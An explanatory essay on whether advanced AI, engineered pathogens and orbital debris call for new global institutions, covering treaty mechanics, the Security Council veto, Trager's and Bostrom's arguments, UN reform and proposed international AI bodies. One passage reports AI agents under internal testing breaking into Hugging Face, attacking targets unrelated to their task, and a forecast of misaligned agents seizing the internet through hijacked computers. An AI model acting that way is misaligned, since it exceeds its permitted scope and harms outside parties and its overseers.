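# Do powerful new technologies call for new global institutions? The arguments and the historical precedents

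## What the question asks and how international bodies work

An international organisation is a body that states create by agreement, with its own organs, staff and budget. Governments have been setting them up for about two hundred years, often because a new way of moving goods or messages across borders had made purely national rules awkward. Scholars and diplomats disagree about whether newer technologies, including advanced artificial intelligence (AI), genetic engineering and large numbers of satellites, call for new organisations. The question is whether existing institutions suffice when a technology lets a single country or company impose a risk on everyone.

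In a recent case, China launched a reconnaissance satellite in March 2026 into an unusual orbit, about 950 kilometres up and against the Earth's rotation, and it broke apart a few months later. Tangermann (2026), in *China Deploys Rare Type of Space Junk That Pollutes Orbit*, reported that the US Space Force was tracking 43 pieces, which are likely to stay up for a very long time because debris at that height can take centuries to fall. Gizmodo's *Chinese Satellite Breaks Apart in Rare Orbit* notes that the fragments could hit another object head-on. That object's owner would have had no say in the launch. Sometimes the responsible government no longer exists. Tingley (2026), in *A dead Soviet satellite just broke apart in orbit (again)*, described a spacecraft that had already fragmented in 2004, thirteen years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

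Suppose a company releases an AI system that can find and exploit flaws in software, and copies of it, through misuse or malfunction, shut down hospital computers in a dozen countries. Those countries' governments can repair the damage and perhaps prosecute someone, but they had no say in how the company trained or tested the system.

An engineered pathogen would be harder still to trace to its source. Manning (2020) argues in *The governance conundrum* that gene editing and synthetic biology have made it easier for groups outside any government to build biological weapons that nobody has yet catalogued. The World Health Organization sets health standards and the Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but Manning thinks neither has caught up with the technology.

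Kavanagh (2019), in *New Tech, New Threats, and New Governance Challenges*, thinks that if each country regulates its own soil without coordinating with others, the rules will probably be ineffective against effects that cross borders, but that multilateral rules are much harder to agree on. This is more a prediction than a finding, and there is some evidence the other way. A large market can export its rules because foreign firms comply in order to keep selling there. Manning notes, for example, that global technology firms doing business in the European Union have widely accepted its privacy standards. But this only works on firms that want customers, so it can't address a hidden laboratory or a satellite that has already exploded.

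### Some terms

A transformative technology is one that could change economies, security or living conditions on the scale of the industrial revolution. Advanced AI is the usual candidate. Satellites alone probably do not qualify, though they raise some of the same problems.

Global commons are areas or resources that no state owns and many can use or damage, such as the high seas, the atmosphere and Earth's orbits. Technology can create a commons, or at least open one up. Manning counts outer space and the internet as examples. But a laboratory or data centre stands on some state's territory and is subject to that state's laws, even when the harm it causes spreads everywhere. Outsiders who want to limit what happens there are asking for a say in another country's internal affairs, which governments tend to resist more than shared rules for the high seas.

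An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others, so the actor tends to ignore it. If a satellite breaks up, its owner loses the satellite, but others bear most of the losses from any collisions the debris causes over the next few centuries. The owner therefore has too little reason to pay for a safer design. Free riding is the corresponding problem among states, in which a state benefits from other states' restraint or spending without contributing. If most countries paid for strict controls on dangerous biological research, a country that did not would be nearly as safe as the rest and would save the money. Every government can see this, so each may wait for the others to go first. The case for an international body usually starts with these problems, because such a body can write down what each state owes and sometimes check whether it delivers.

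### How states create an organisation and give it powers

An organisation usually begins as a treaty. Delegates negotiate a text that names the body, sets out its powers, and fixes how members vote and pay. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) requires all participating states to consent to the final text, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of those voting are enough unless the same majority chooses another rule.

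Adopting a treaty's text does not bind a state, and signing it usually doesn't either. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear energy, explains the stages in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Where a treaty requires ratification, a state that signs expresses its willingness to continue the process and must not defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state consents to be bound when it ratifies. The interval between signing and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs. A state that never signed can often join later, which is called accession.

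Even then the treaty may not yet apply. It enters into force on a date set in its text or once a condition set there is met, commonly a certain number of ratifications. The wait varies widely. States signed the United Nations Charter on 26 June 1945, and it came into force on 24 October. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in May 1969 and did not come into force until January 1980.

Once the treaty is in force, the organisation needs people and money. Most large organisations have an assembly of all members, a smaller governing council that meets more often, and a secretariat of permanent staff who prepare and carry out decisions. In the United Nations, these are the General Assembly, the fifteen-seat Security Council and the Secretariat. The General Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among the members. Under the United Nations Charter, a state that falls two years behind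 on its contributions loses its vote in the Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. Losing that vote is a mild penalty for a large contributor. An organisation funded by its members depends on their continued goodwill, whatever its founding treaty authorises it to do.

International bodies rest on the consent of states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty binds its parties and creates no obligations for other states unless they agree. A rule can also become binding through custom, when states come to recognise it as law, but this process is generally less tidy. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it, so updating a treaty as a technology changes can leave some members bound by the old version and others by the new.

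States can also leave, and many treaties set out how. If a treaty has no rule on withdrawal, a party may withdraw only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice.

### The Security Council and the veto

The main exception is the Security Council. The General Assembly can mostly only recommend, but UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to peace, it may order economic sanctions, cut a country's communications, and ultimately authorise force. It can also lay down general rules. Manning cites Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to act against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including to groups outside government. No parliament had to ratify that resolution before it applied. The Council's power still rests on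 consent in a sense, but states gave that consent once, when they joined the UN, and it covers decisions that nobody could then foresee.

A binding Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026, which blocked 265 proposals. In one of the latest cases, eleven members supported a draft resolution on the security of shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, but China and Russia vetoed it (UN News, *Security Council*, 2026).

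Use of the veto has been rising. According to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. The count leaves out drafts that governments weaken or never put to a vote because they expect a veto, and these are hard to document. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on its peaceful settlement, but this clause has gone unused for decades. The Council is the only body that could impose rules about a technology on every state, but its five permanent members are among the states most likely to have the technology, and they can veto any rules that would bind them.

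Some bodies have authority without a treaty. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit corporation with an international board, allocates internet addresses and domain names worldwide, which Manning describes as global regulatory authority. But ICANN has no capacity to deal with crime or attacks on the network it helps to run.

### What such a body can do

International bodies vary widely in how much they require of their members. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, sorts these bodies into seven models. Emergency response and the distribution of benefits do not fit easily on a scale of strength, but most of the other five roughly do.

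Sharing science is at the weak end of what international bodies do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research so that governments can argue from a common set of facts, and it deliberately does not tell them what to do.

Setting standards requires a little more. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), as it is now called, is one of the oldest international organisations and began by setting standards for the telegraph. In the middle of the nineteenth century each country had its own telegraph system, and clerks had to stop messages at the frontier, translate them and hand them over for retransmission. Twenty states signed the first International Telegraph Convention in Paris on 17 May 1865, after what the ITU describes as two and a half months of arduous negotiations. The convention standardised equipment, operating instructions and charges. Three years later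 the members gave the union an office in Berne, which opened with a staff of three. Radio later raised similar problems. According to an ITU history, an American shore station refused a message from Prince Henry of Prussia, who was at sea, in 1902 because his ship carried equipment of a different type and nationality. The German government called a conference the following year, and rules for radio followed in 1906. They now run to more than a thousand pages and also cover satellite orbits.

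Coordinating national rules goes further, since governments have to change their own law. The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine has done this for longer than any other body. The Congress of Vienna created it in 1815, and the study *The Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine* calls it the first modern international organisation, though its founders intended only a standing diplomatic conference with no power of its own. Its first task, a convention on free navigation, took until 1831. For decades afterwards, according to the commission's *History*, it could only propose provisions, which the member states then had to ratify. From 1868 the members could adopt common regulations, which any of them could veto, and they wrote these into national law. The regulations covered boatmen's licences, policing and the carriage of dangerous goods. The five present members still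 decide unanimously, according to Waterborne's *Central Commission for the Navigation of the Rhine*, and the resolutions bind them. The commission has survived the withdrawal of Germany and Italy in 1936 and of Britain in 1993.

Inspection means letting outsiders in to look, as the IAEA does at civilian nuclear sites. Enforcement means penalizing a state that breaks the rules, and the Security Council is the clearest example, within the limits of the veto. Without the Council, the legal remedies are limited. The Vienna Convention lets the other parties to a treaty, if they all agree, suspend or end it in response to a serious breach. Ending a trade agreement might hurt the offender, but ending a treaty against a dangerous activity would mainly free everyone else to take it up too.

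Finally, in a joint project, states pool money, staff and equipment to build something together. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs a shared physics laboratory near Geneva, where the World Wide Web originated. It belongs at the top of the scale because its members hand over so much, even though it has no power to coerce them. Such projects may not survive political rivalry. In 2020, Manning doubted that the 1998 International Space Station agreement, which includes both the United States and Russia, could be repeated in the political climate of the time.

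The telegraph union and the Rhine commission show that international bodies are an old response to practical problems, and that a weak one can gain powers over time. They are less useful as models for controlling risk. A country that joined the telegraph union gained at once because its messages got through, and one that stayed out mostly harmed itself. But a country that stays out of an agreement to limit dangerous research may do better than those that join, because it keeps the advantage of doing the research and still benefits from the safety created by the others' restraint.

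### Four positions

Some writers want standing bodies that monitor new technologies in general, so that governments do not have to start from nothing each time. Others want a dedicated international agency for AI, arguing that its risks are too large and too distinctive for any existing mandate. A third group would rather extend and connect existing organisations, accepting several partly overlapping institutions with no single body above them (a "regime complex"). A fourth group opposes any new global authority and prefers national law, existing treaties and agreements among smaller groups of states.

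Much of the disagreement is about facts. A dedicated agency looks more attractive if a risk can only be contained when every major country takes part, and less attractive if a few states could largely contain it themselves or if voluntary rules would be enough. It also matters whether anyone could verify compliance and whether the most powerful states would accept limits on themselves. Speed matters too, because if a body takes fifteen years to agree on its first convention, the technology may have changed by then. The most basic question is whether past treaties and agencies achieved what their founders wanted.

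## The case for standing bodies that watch over new technologies

The most general argument for new institutions is that dangerous inventions will keep arriving, and governments will handle them badly if they start every negotiation from nothing. Robert Trager, a professor of international relations, makes this argument at length in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022). He begins with talks in Geneva in December 2021 on lethal autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human operator. Most governments wanted rules, but after eight years of discussions under an existing arms treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks.

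Trager thinks this is what usually happens. Governments first have to work out what a technology can do and which rules would help, and then win over the states that expect to gain from it. Meanwhile the technology spreads, and taking a capability away from those who have it is much harder than keeping others from getting it. AI may also speed up discovery by taking over some of the thinking, though Trager's argument doesn't depend on this. Although each technology needs its own rules, Trager thinks the interests at stake and the institutions that work are similar enough from case to case that states can prepare for the next technology before they know what it is. Trager therefore concludes that states should set up permanent, well-funded international bodies to monitor new technologies and propose rules early.

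This proposal is fairly modest because the bodies would only watch and recommend, and governments would still decide. Trager leaves open how many bodies there should be, who would sit on them and what they would cost.

### Trager's four cases

Trager worries about autonomous weapons because they don't each need an operator, so an army could build them in large numbers and use them in swarms. They would also be hard to predict, because a weapon that has to outwit other machines must surprise its enemies and may surprise its designers too. If these weapons kill a country's leader and nobody can tell who sent them, its government may retaliate against the wrong country. Trager doubts that a complete ban is possible, because some powerful states want these weapons and would refuse intrusive inspections. Trager instead proposes copying the nuclear arrangement, in which a few states keep the technology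 and have a reason to stop it spreading, while the others give it up in return for security guarantees.

However, the Geneva talks don't fit the wider argument well. Governments there already had a treaty, a regular forum and eight years to negotiate. They lacked agreement among the states most likely to build the weapons, and a monitoring body would not have produced it. Trager accepts that arms control generally fails where it would limit powerful states.

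The next case is misaligned AI, which pursues something other than what people want from it. Trager's everyday example is the social media algorithm that maximises attention and may push users towards political extremes. Developers racing each other have a reason to cut corners on safety, as the designers of the Chernobyl reactor apparently did for efficiency. In 2022 Trager found it difficult to sketch an effective international response. Because nobody yet knew which rules to write, AI is the weakest of the four cases for writing rules in advance, but perhaps the strongest for a standing body to monitor the technology.

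Nuclear deterrence is an old problem that new technology could make worse. Faster missiles, attacks on command systems and better tracking of an enemy's forces would all make a government less sure that its weapons could survive a first strike. It might then decide to launch at the first sign of an attack, or leave the decision to a machine. Trager wants states to agree on a list of destabilising technologies that none of them will pursue. This case supports a general body better than the others because the danger comes from several technologies combined. An agency that inspects nuclear material and an agency that tests AI models could both do their jobs well and still miss it.

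Trager's last case is biological engineering. In 2012 Dutch researchers showed that fairly common laboratory techniques could make the H5N1 flu virus far more contagious, though also less deadly. The tools have since become cheaper, and some high schools teach gene editing. During the Cold War only a few national leaders could cause a global catastrophe, but Trager thinks many individuals now have that potential.

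One safeguard is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Most companies that "print" DNA to order follow voluntary guidelines under which they check the customer and compare the requested sequence with known pathogens, but some do not. Even if firms with nine-tenths of the market screened their orders, someone planning an attack would need to find only one firm that did not. An attacker could also order from a country that does not require screening. Trager therefore wants mandatory global rules, with help for countries that lack the means to apply them. A further layer of defence would be routine testing of populations for new pathogens and quick quarantine when one turns up.

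### How a small yearly risk adds up

In a footnote on nuclear deterrence, Trager notes that if the chance of destruction is 1 percent in any given year, the chance over a thousand years is more than 99.99 percent. The chance of surviving that long is 0.99 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.00004. At the same yearly risk, the chance of destruction within a century is 63 percent. For a 90 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in ten thousand.

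The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the risk is the same every year and that each year is independent of the last. Neither is likely over a thousand years. If the risk varies, the chance of survival is roughly e<sup>−R</sup>, where R is the sum of the yearly risks, so the result depends on whether that sum grows without limit. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every fifty years, the chance of destruction levels off at about 52 percent, with most of the danger in the first century. That is still terrible, but far from near-certain. If new technologies instead push the yearly risk up, Trager's figure is too low for any given period.

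Nobody knows the real yearly figure either. In a note to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom collects some opinions on the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two. One scholar, working from a list of near misses, estimated that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Others, including the political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, hold that the probability was very low throughout.

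This disagreement affects how the risk accumulates, because the same unknown rate applies to every year. Suppose the yearly risk is either 1 percent or one in ten thousand, and the two are equally likely. The chance of destruction within a thousand years is then about 55 percent. Compounding the average of the two rates would wrongly give 99.4 percent. Eight decades without a nuclear war are only slight evidence for the lower rate, since the world would have about a 45 percent chance of getting through them even at 1 percent a year. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 31 percent.

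The footnote therefore shows that a risk which looks tolerable for one government's term in office is not tolerable indefinitely and has to come down. It does not show that civilisation is almost certainly doomed under present arrangements, and Trager offers the 1 percent only as an illustration. The calculation also does not show whether an international monitoring body would reduce the risk.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

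Bostrom makes a more abstract argument for stronger institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful, or a mixed blessing). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than care.

Nuclear weapons show what a black ball might look like. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Nobody knew that until physicists had done the work. If a nuclear explosion had required only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery, any competent student could have destroyed a city, and some would have. Banning those materials would have disrupted much of ordinary life.

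The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups on their territory from breaking the law, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are involved. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

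Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities by what goes wrong, and the remedies differ accordingly:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes".** Mass destruction becomes so easy that a handful of malicious people is enough. The main remedy is extremely effective policing inside each country. Global governance comes in because a single country that refused to police its citizens could endanger everyone.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike".** A few powerful actors, usually states, gain both the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to use them. If submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each nuclear power might fear that waiting meant losing everything. Domestic policing does not help when the governments themselves are the danger.
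- **Type 2b, "worse global warming".** A great many people each do something slightly harmful that benefits them. Bostrom guesses that a gain of less than 1 percent of annual income might be enough to tempt half the world's population. States would have to agree on limits and hold one another to them.
- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets".** The technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated governments would go ahead with it. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium. Agreement between states is not much use against a mistake they all share, though more careful study might be.

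Bostrom's argument against waiting until a particular danger is in plain view is the part of his paper that helps Trager most. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and build the institutions to carry it out, and a single holdout can delay them for decades. After a clear warning, protection might be needed much sooner than that. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, and they still managed only limited disarmament.

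Bostrom does not go as far as calling for world government, though people sometimes read the paper that way. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The possibility that it is true is one reason to want stronger global governance, and Bostrom does not try to weigh it against opposing reasons, such as the danger that a global authority becomes oppressive. It supports only an ability to settle the few disputes where failure would be catastrophic, which a single dominant superpower could in principle provide as well as an international organisation could. For the near term, Bostrom suggests partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and DNA synthesis by a few closely monitored providers instead of on machines that anyone can buy.

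Anyone fully convinced by Bostrom's argument will find Trager's proposal too weak. A body that monitors and recommends could not stop a state from striking first or force it to police its laboratories, so it would leave the semi-anarchic condition mostly intact. The urn also poses a problem for any kind of monitoring, because in the simple version nobody can tell a ball's colour before drawing it, and a watcher would have nothing to watch for. Bostrom then gives the balls different textures, which offer some clue to their colours. The value of a standing body depends a good deal on how informative those textures are. Cheaper DNA printing gives plenty of warning, but the misjudged lithium isotope gave none.

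### What the United Nations proposed and what governments kept

The United Nations report *Our Common Agenda* (2021), by Secretary-General António Guterres, comes closest to an official statement of the general case. Guterres argued that because nobody knows whether the next extreme event will be a pandemic, a cyberattack, a nuclear incident or a scientific development gone wrong, preparations should not depend on the type of crisis. He proposed that the UN give governments a report on global risks every five years, supported by a new "Futures Lab", to help them anticipate crises. This was the part of his plan most similar to Trager's monitoring body.

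Two other proposals drew more attention. One concerned the Trusteeship Council, which supervised territories on their way to self-government until it became inactive in 1994. Guterres invited states to turn it into a forum that would speak for future generations and advise on the global commons. SDG Action's *A new trustee for the global commons* says the UN Charter leaves some room for this because it refers to "areas" rather than "territories". Espinosa and Türk (2021) welcomed the prospect of a council for the ocean, the atmosphere and outer space. The other proposal was an Emergency Platform, a set of procedures for bringing governments, UN agencies, banks, companies and experts together in a major crisis. Guterres stressed that it would not be a permanent body. It would start automatically once a crisis was large enough, so it would act only after the harm had begun.

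Some governments objected even to this. *Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) traces the idea through successive drafts of the agreement that states were to adopt in September 2024. The January draft had a single "Emergency Platform". By May this had become "emergency platforms", lower-case and plural, to make clear that it was not an institution. In July the negotiators added the principle of national consent and a promise not to interfere with the Security Council. Peter Hoffman, who studies the UN at The New School in New York, still expected governments to agree on some kind of coordination mechanism.

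States agreed to less in *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote on 22 September. The Pact does not include the platforms. Instead, states ask the Secretary-General to "consider approaches" to complex global shocks, within existing authorities and without duplicating what other bodies do. The passages on reforming UN organs cover the Security Council, the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and the Peacebuilding Commission, but not the Trusteeship Council. Strategic foresight remains as a skill that the UN should improve. On space debris, states agreed to discuss new frameworks through the existing UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The Pact also came with a Global Digital Compact, and one of its five objectives is better international governance of AI, but only for non-military uses. Some states wanted to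 limit the Pact further. Global Issues, in *Pact for the Future* (2024), reported that Russia, Iran, North Korea, Syria and others had proposed a last-minute amendment against intervention in any matter of national sovereignty, which the Assembly declined to take up.

The follow-up has been slow. According to the United Nations' *Action 54(a)*, officials formed an internal task team in 2025, wrote a short paper and planned to consult governments at the end of that year. The formal review of the Pact is due in 2028, according to IISD (2026). The UN is also short of money. Global Issues' *UN80 Initiative* (2026) lists a 21 percent cut in posts for 2026 among the achievements of the UN's current reform programme. This is not a promising time to ask the UN for the well-resourced bodies Trager called for.

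Over three years, governments reduced a proposal for a body that would have been only temporary and advisory to a request for ideas. This does not prove that a monitoring body would be useless.

### Whether one body can know enough

A general body might lack the expertise to be useful. Trager's own cases support this concern, since drone swarms, AI models, missile submarines and engineered viruses need different specialists and different remedies. Critics made a similar complaint about the Emergency Platform. According to Hoffman, they argued that no single instrument could suit every kind of shock, that the platform would duplicate the work of existing agencies, and that it might encroach on their mandates. They also noted that it came with no new money.

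In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, Jamie Metzl argues that separate dangers such as pandemics and nuclear weapons stem from the same failure of states to act together. Metzl compares dealing with them one at a time to making a new vaccine for every strain of flu. A world that solved pandemics but not nuclear weapons would still be in mortal danger. Metzl proposes that each country appoint one coordinator for all global challenges, because separate coordinators for each issue would work at cross purposes. A new UN-linked body would bring the national coordinators together, run crisis exercises and grade every country's preparedness once a year.

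The vaccine comparison works only if the hard part is the same for each technology, and only some of it is. Persuading states to share the cost, or to give up an advantage when they don't trust their rivals, is much the same problem for pathogens as for AI. But knowing which DNA sequences to screen for doesn't help anyone test an AI model. This suggests a small staff of generalists who look for new dangers and combinations of old ones, borrow specialists as needed, and hand detailed work to others. Metzl, too, wants specialised institutions for AI and synthetic biology alongside the general body. The telegraph union did something similar when it took on radio, although it stayed within communications.

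### Whether early rules regulate the wrong thing

Trager would sometimes regulate a technology before it exists, and argues that uncertainty should often favour the status quo when a step cannot be undone. But the drafters of such a rule could guess wrong. For example, a rule that makes gene-synthesis companies compare orders with a list of known pathogens does little against a new pathogen, and it may do little against anyone once laboratories can print DNA on their own machines. Rules can also backfire. Trager mentions critics of the nuclear regime who think that sharing civilian technology with states that renounced the bomb led some of them to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

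Early rules can fail even when their drafters foresee the danger, because states do not want to be bound once a weapon is useful. At the Hague in 1899, four years before the first powered aeroplane flight, governments banned the dropping of bombs from balloons or by similar new methods. But they agreed to the ban for only five years, and in the twentieth century their successors bombed cities from the air on a vast scale.

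The objection is stronger against binding rules than against monitoring. A mistake in a treaty can stay in force for years among members that reject the amendment correcting it. A standing body could correct its guidance at its next meeting, but states and companies would be free to ignore that guidance, as some DNA suppliers already ignore the screening guidelines.

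## The case for an international agency for AI

People who want an international agency for AI usually begin with competition. A company that spends three extra months testing a model earns nothing from it during those months, while a rival that skips the tests can win its customers. Governments face similar pressure because they expect the strongest models to bring economic and military advantages. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that opponents of regulation already appeal to national competitiveness, and think this pressure may grow as AI improves.

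Harm from AI also crosses borders. Ho and colleagues think national rules may be ineffective even inside the country that adopts them, because its citizens use foreign AI products and can be harmed by accidents and misuse in other countries.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. That is a forecast, and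 nobody was hurt in the actual incident, but the incident shows that a model can cause trouble outside the company before it is released. Rules that apply only to products on sale would therefore come too late.

Supporters of an agency also argue that strict rules in one country let developers elsewhere take the lead, even if no laboratory moves abroad. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the US and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

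Competition doesn't always reward carelessness, though. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy each other's good practices. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task), and that this makes its rivals race too. Amodei no longer thinks good examples are enough, and wants governments to help slow the industry down. This is a notable concession from someone who built a company on the race to the top, even though critics have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that would favour it.

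### Four bodies with different jobs

All this supports some kind of joint rules but leaves open what an agency would do. *International AI Institutions* counts forty-nine proposals for new AI bodies. Ho and colleagues, who include Robert Trager and employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, divide the possible tasks among four institutions.

One proposal is a Commission on Frontier AI, where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose models at the time. It would bring experts together to assess what these models can do and which safeguards work, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. France and Canada proposed a similar body in 2018, which became the looser Global Partnership on AI, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in 2025.

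The climate panel, the IPCC, had much more research to draw on than an AI panel would. It was founded after almost two decades of international assessments, and its latest assessment when Ho and colleagues were writing drew on 14,000 scientific papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI is thin, and companies hold much of the data. This also makes political interference harder to resist. Government representatives review the IPCC's key documents line by line, but any change they request must be consistent with the underlying scientific report. That rule offers little protection if the science itself is in dispute. Ho and colleagues suspect that smaller and less formal panels may cope better with the speed at which AI develops.

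The Advanced AI Governance Organization is closest to what most people probably mean by an AI agency. It would write safety standards, such as requirements for companies to assess a model's risks before training or releasing it, protect it from theft, and monitor it after release. It would also help governments turn those standards into law. It might check compliance too. States could report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement, or the organisation could review each country's laws and how well its regulators enforce them. The most intrusive version would send inspectors into large data centres.

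Standards take a long time to negotiate, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available. The organisation would have to keep deciding which systems were dangerous enough to regulate and which everyone should be free to use. Ho and colleagues suggest that a few leading AI states could deal with urgent risks first. That would be faster, but the countries they left out might be harder to enlist later.

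A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI for countries that private companies serve badly, for example because a model works poorly in their languages. Ho and colleagues compare it to Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for poorer countries. The comparison is weaker on safety, because anyone who obtains a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them without limit, while a vaccine dose can be used only once. The Collaborative might also use its models to repair security flaws in power grids or hospitals, but an attacker could use the same models to find those flaws. Poorer countries would still need the education and infrastructure to use AI.

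The fourth body, an AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers computing power, engineers and access to advanced models to work out how to make AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Companies may refuse to share models worth billions, and safety researchers who leave for the project would no longer be close to the systems they study. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments as a partial answer to the second problem. The first may also be manageable, since researchers can do a good deal of testing by sending questions to a model without holding a copy. Studying a model's internal workings requires its weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough. The project is probably the easiest of the four to agree on because no state would have to restrict anything, but for the same reason it would do little about the race.

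The Governance Organization and the Collaborative could help each other, because states would get access to good AI as a reward for accepting the rules. States made a similar bargain over nuclear energy. But Ho and colleagues don't claim that their grouping is the best one. They also leave open whether states should create new organisations for these tasks or give them to existing ones, so their paper makes a better case for the tasks than for a new agency.

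### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an agency with a way to pressure states that would rather stay out. The International AI Organisation would set minimum standards for how countries oversee AI, then certify countries rather than companies. Certified states would agree to ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

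This kind of pressure has precedents. States keep out aircraft from countries that lack approval under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Financial Action Task Force has persuaded many states that are not full members to adopt its standards against money laundering, because those states see doing so as in their own interest.

Suppose a medium-sized country hosts a developer that trains a powerful model without testing whether it would help someone make a biological weapon. The organisation's reviewers would examine the country's laws and its regulator, find that nobody in the government has the authority to order such tests, and withhold the certificate. The organisation could not fine anyone, so the certified governments would have to act, each under its own law, by blocking the model and any goods that depend on it. The ban could cover a car designed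 with the model's help, and members that export chips would stop selling them to the country.

Suppose the country earns $10 billion a year from exports that depend on this AI, of which 20 percent is profit, and that a proper regulator and the required tests would cost $1 billion a year. If all the customers are in certified countries, the ban costs $2 billion a year in profit, so complying is cheaper. If only half of them are, the ban costs $1 billion, the same as complying, and the government has no financial reason to change unless losing the chips hurts more. The scheme's first few members would therefore have little influence, but the pressure would grow as large markets joined. The ban would also hit the carmaker, which had nothing to do with the missing tests. That seems unfair, but the scheme is meant to work partly by giving the carmaker a reason to lobby its government for proper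 regulation.

Suppose the uncertified country makes the advanced chips that everyone else's AI runs on. Refusing to sell it chips would be pointless, and the other members could not ban its exports without shutting down much of their own AI industry. It could also retaliate by refusing to sell them chips. Ho and colleagues note that the chip supply chain runs through a few countries, and in 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands were already restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A certifying body could use such restrictions to enforce its standards only while those states remained willing members.

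A country with the leading models would be nearly as hard to punish. Members would have to stop using the best available AI in their hospitals and cyber defences, and each would be tempted to make an exception. If the country also had a large home market, as the US and China do, the ban might hurt the members more than the country.

Trade restrictions also miss some of the danger. A developer can bypass customs by putting a model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. A secret military project has no sales to restrict, and the proposal covers only civilian AI anyway. The OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems during a test, when there was no product to ban. A certified country might have had rules on such testing, so the scheme could still have helped, but only through its national regulator.

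### Building AI together

States could also pool their AI projects into one, which would remove the race between those that took part. The usual model is CERN, which twelve European states founded in 1954, largely because particle accelerators cost more than any of them wanted to spend alone. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Publication would suit safety research, which everyone should have, but publishing how to build the most capable models would help the people an agency is supposed to stop. CERN also had no commercial rivals, whereas private companies already build the leading AI systems and would have to join, sell their AI businesses or stop.

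Intelsat, a consortium that built and ran communications satellites, is a closer commercial match. Eleven countries signed its founding agreements in 1964. Members owned the system jointly and voted in proportion to their investment, so the American company Comsat began with a majority of the votes. Comsat also managed the satellites, the first of which went into service in 1965. The US share of the votes fell under new agreements that took effect in 1973. The members turned Intelsat into a private company in 2001.

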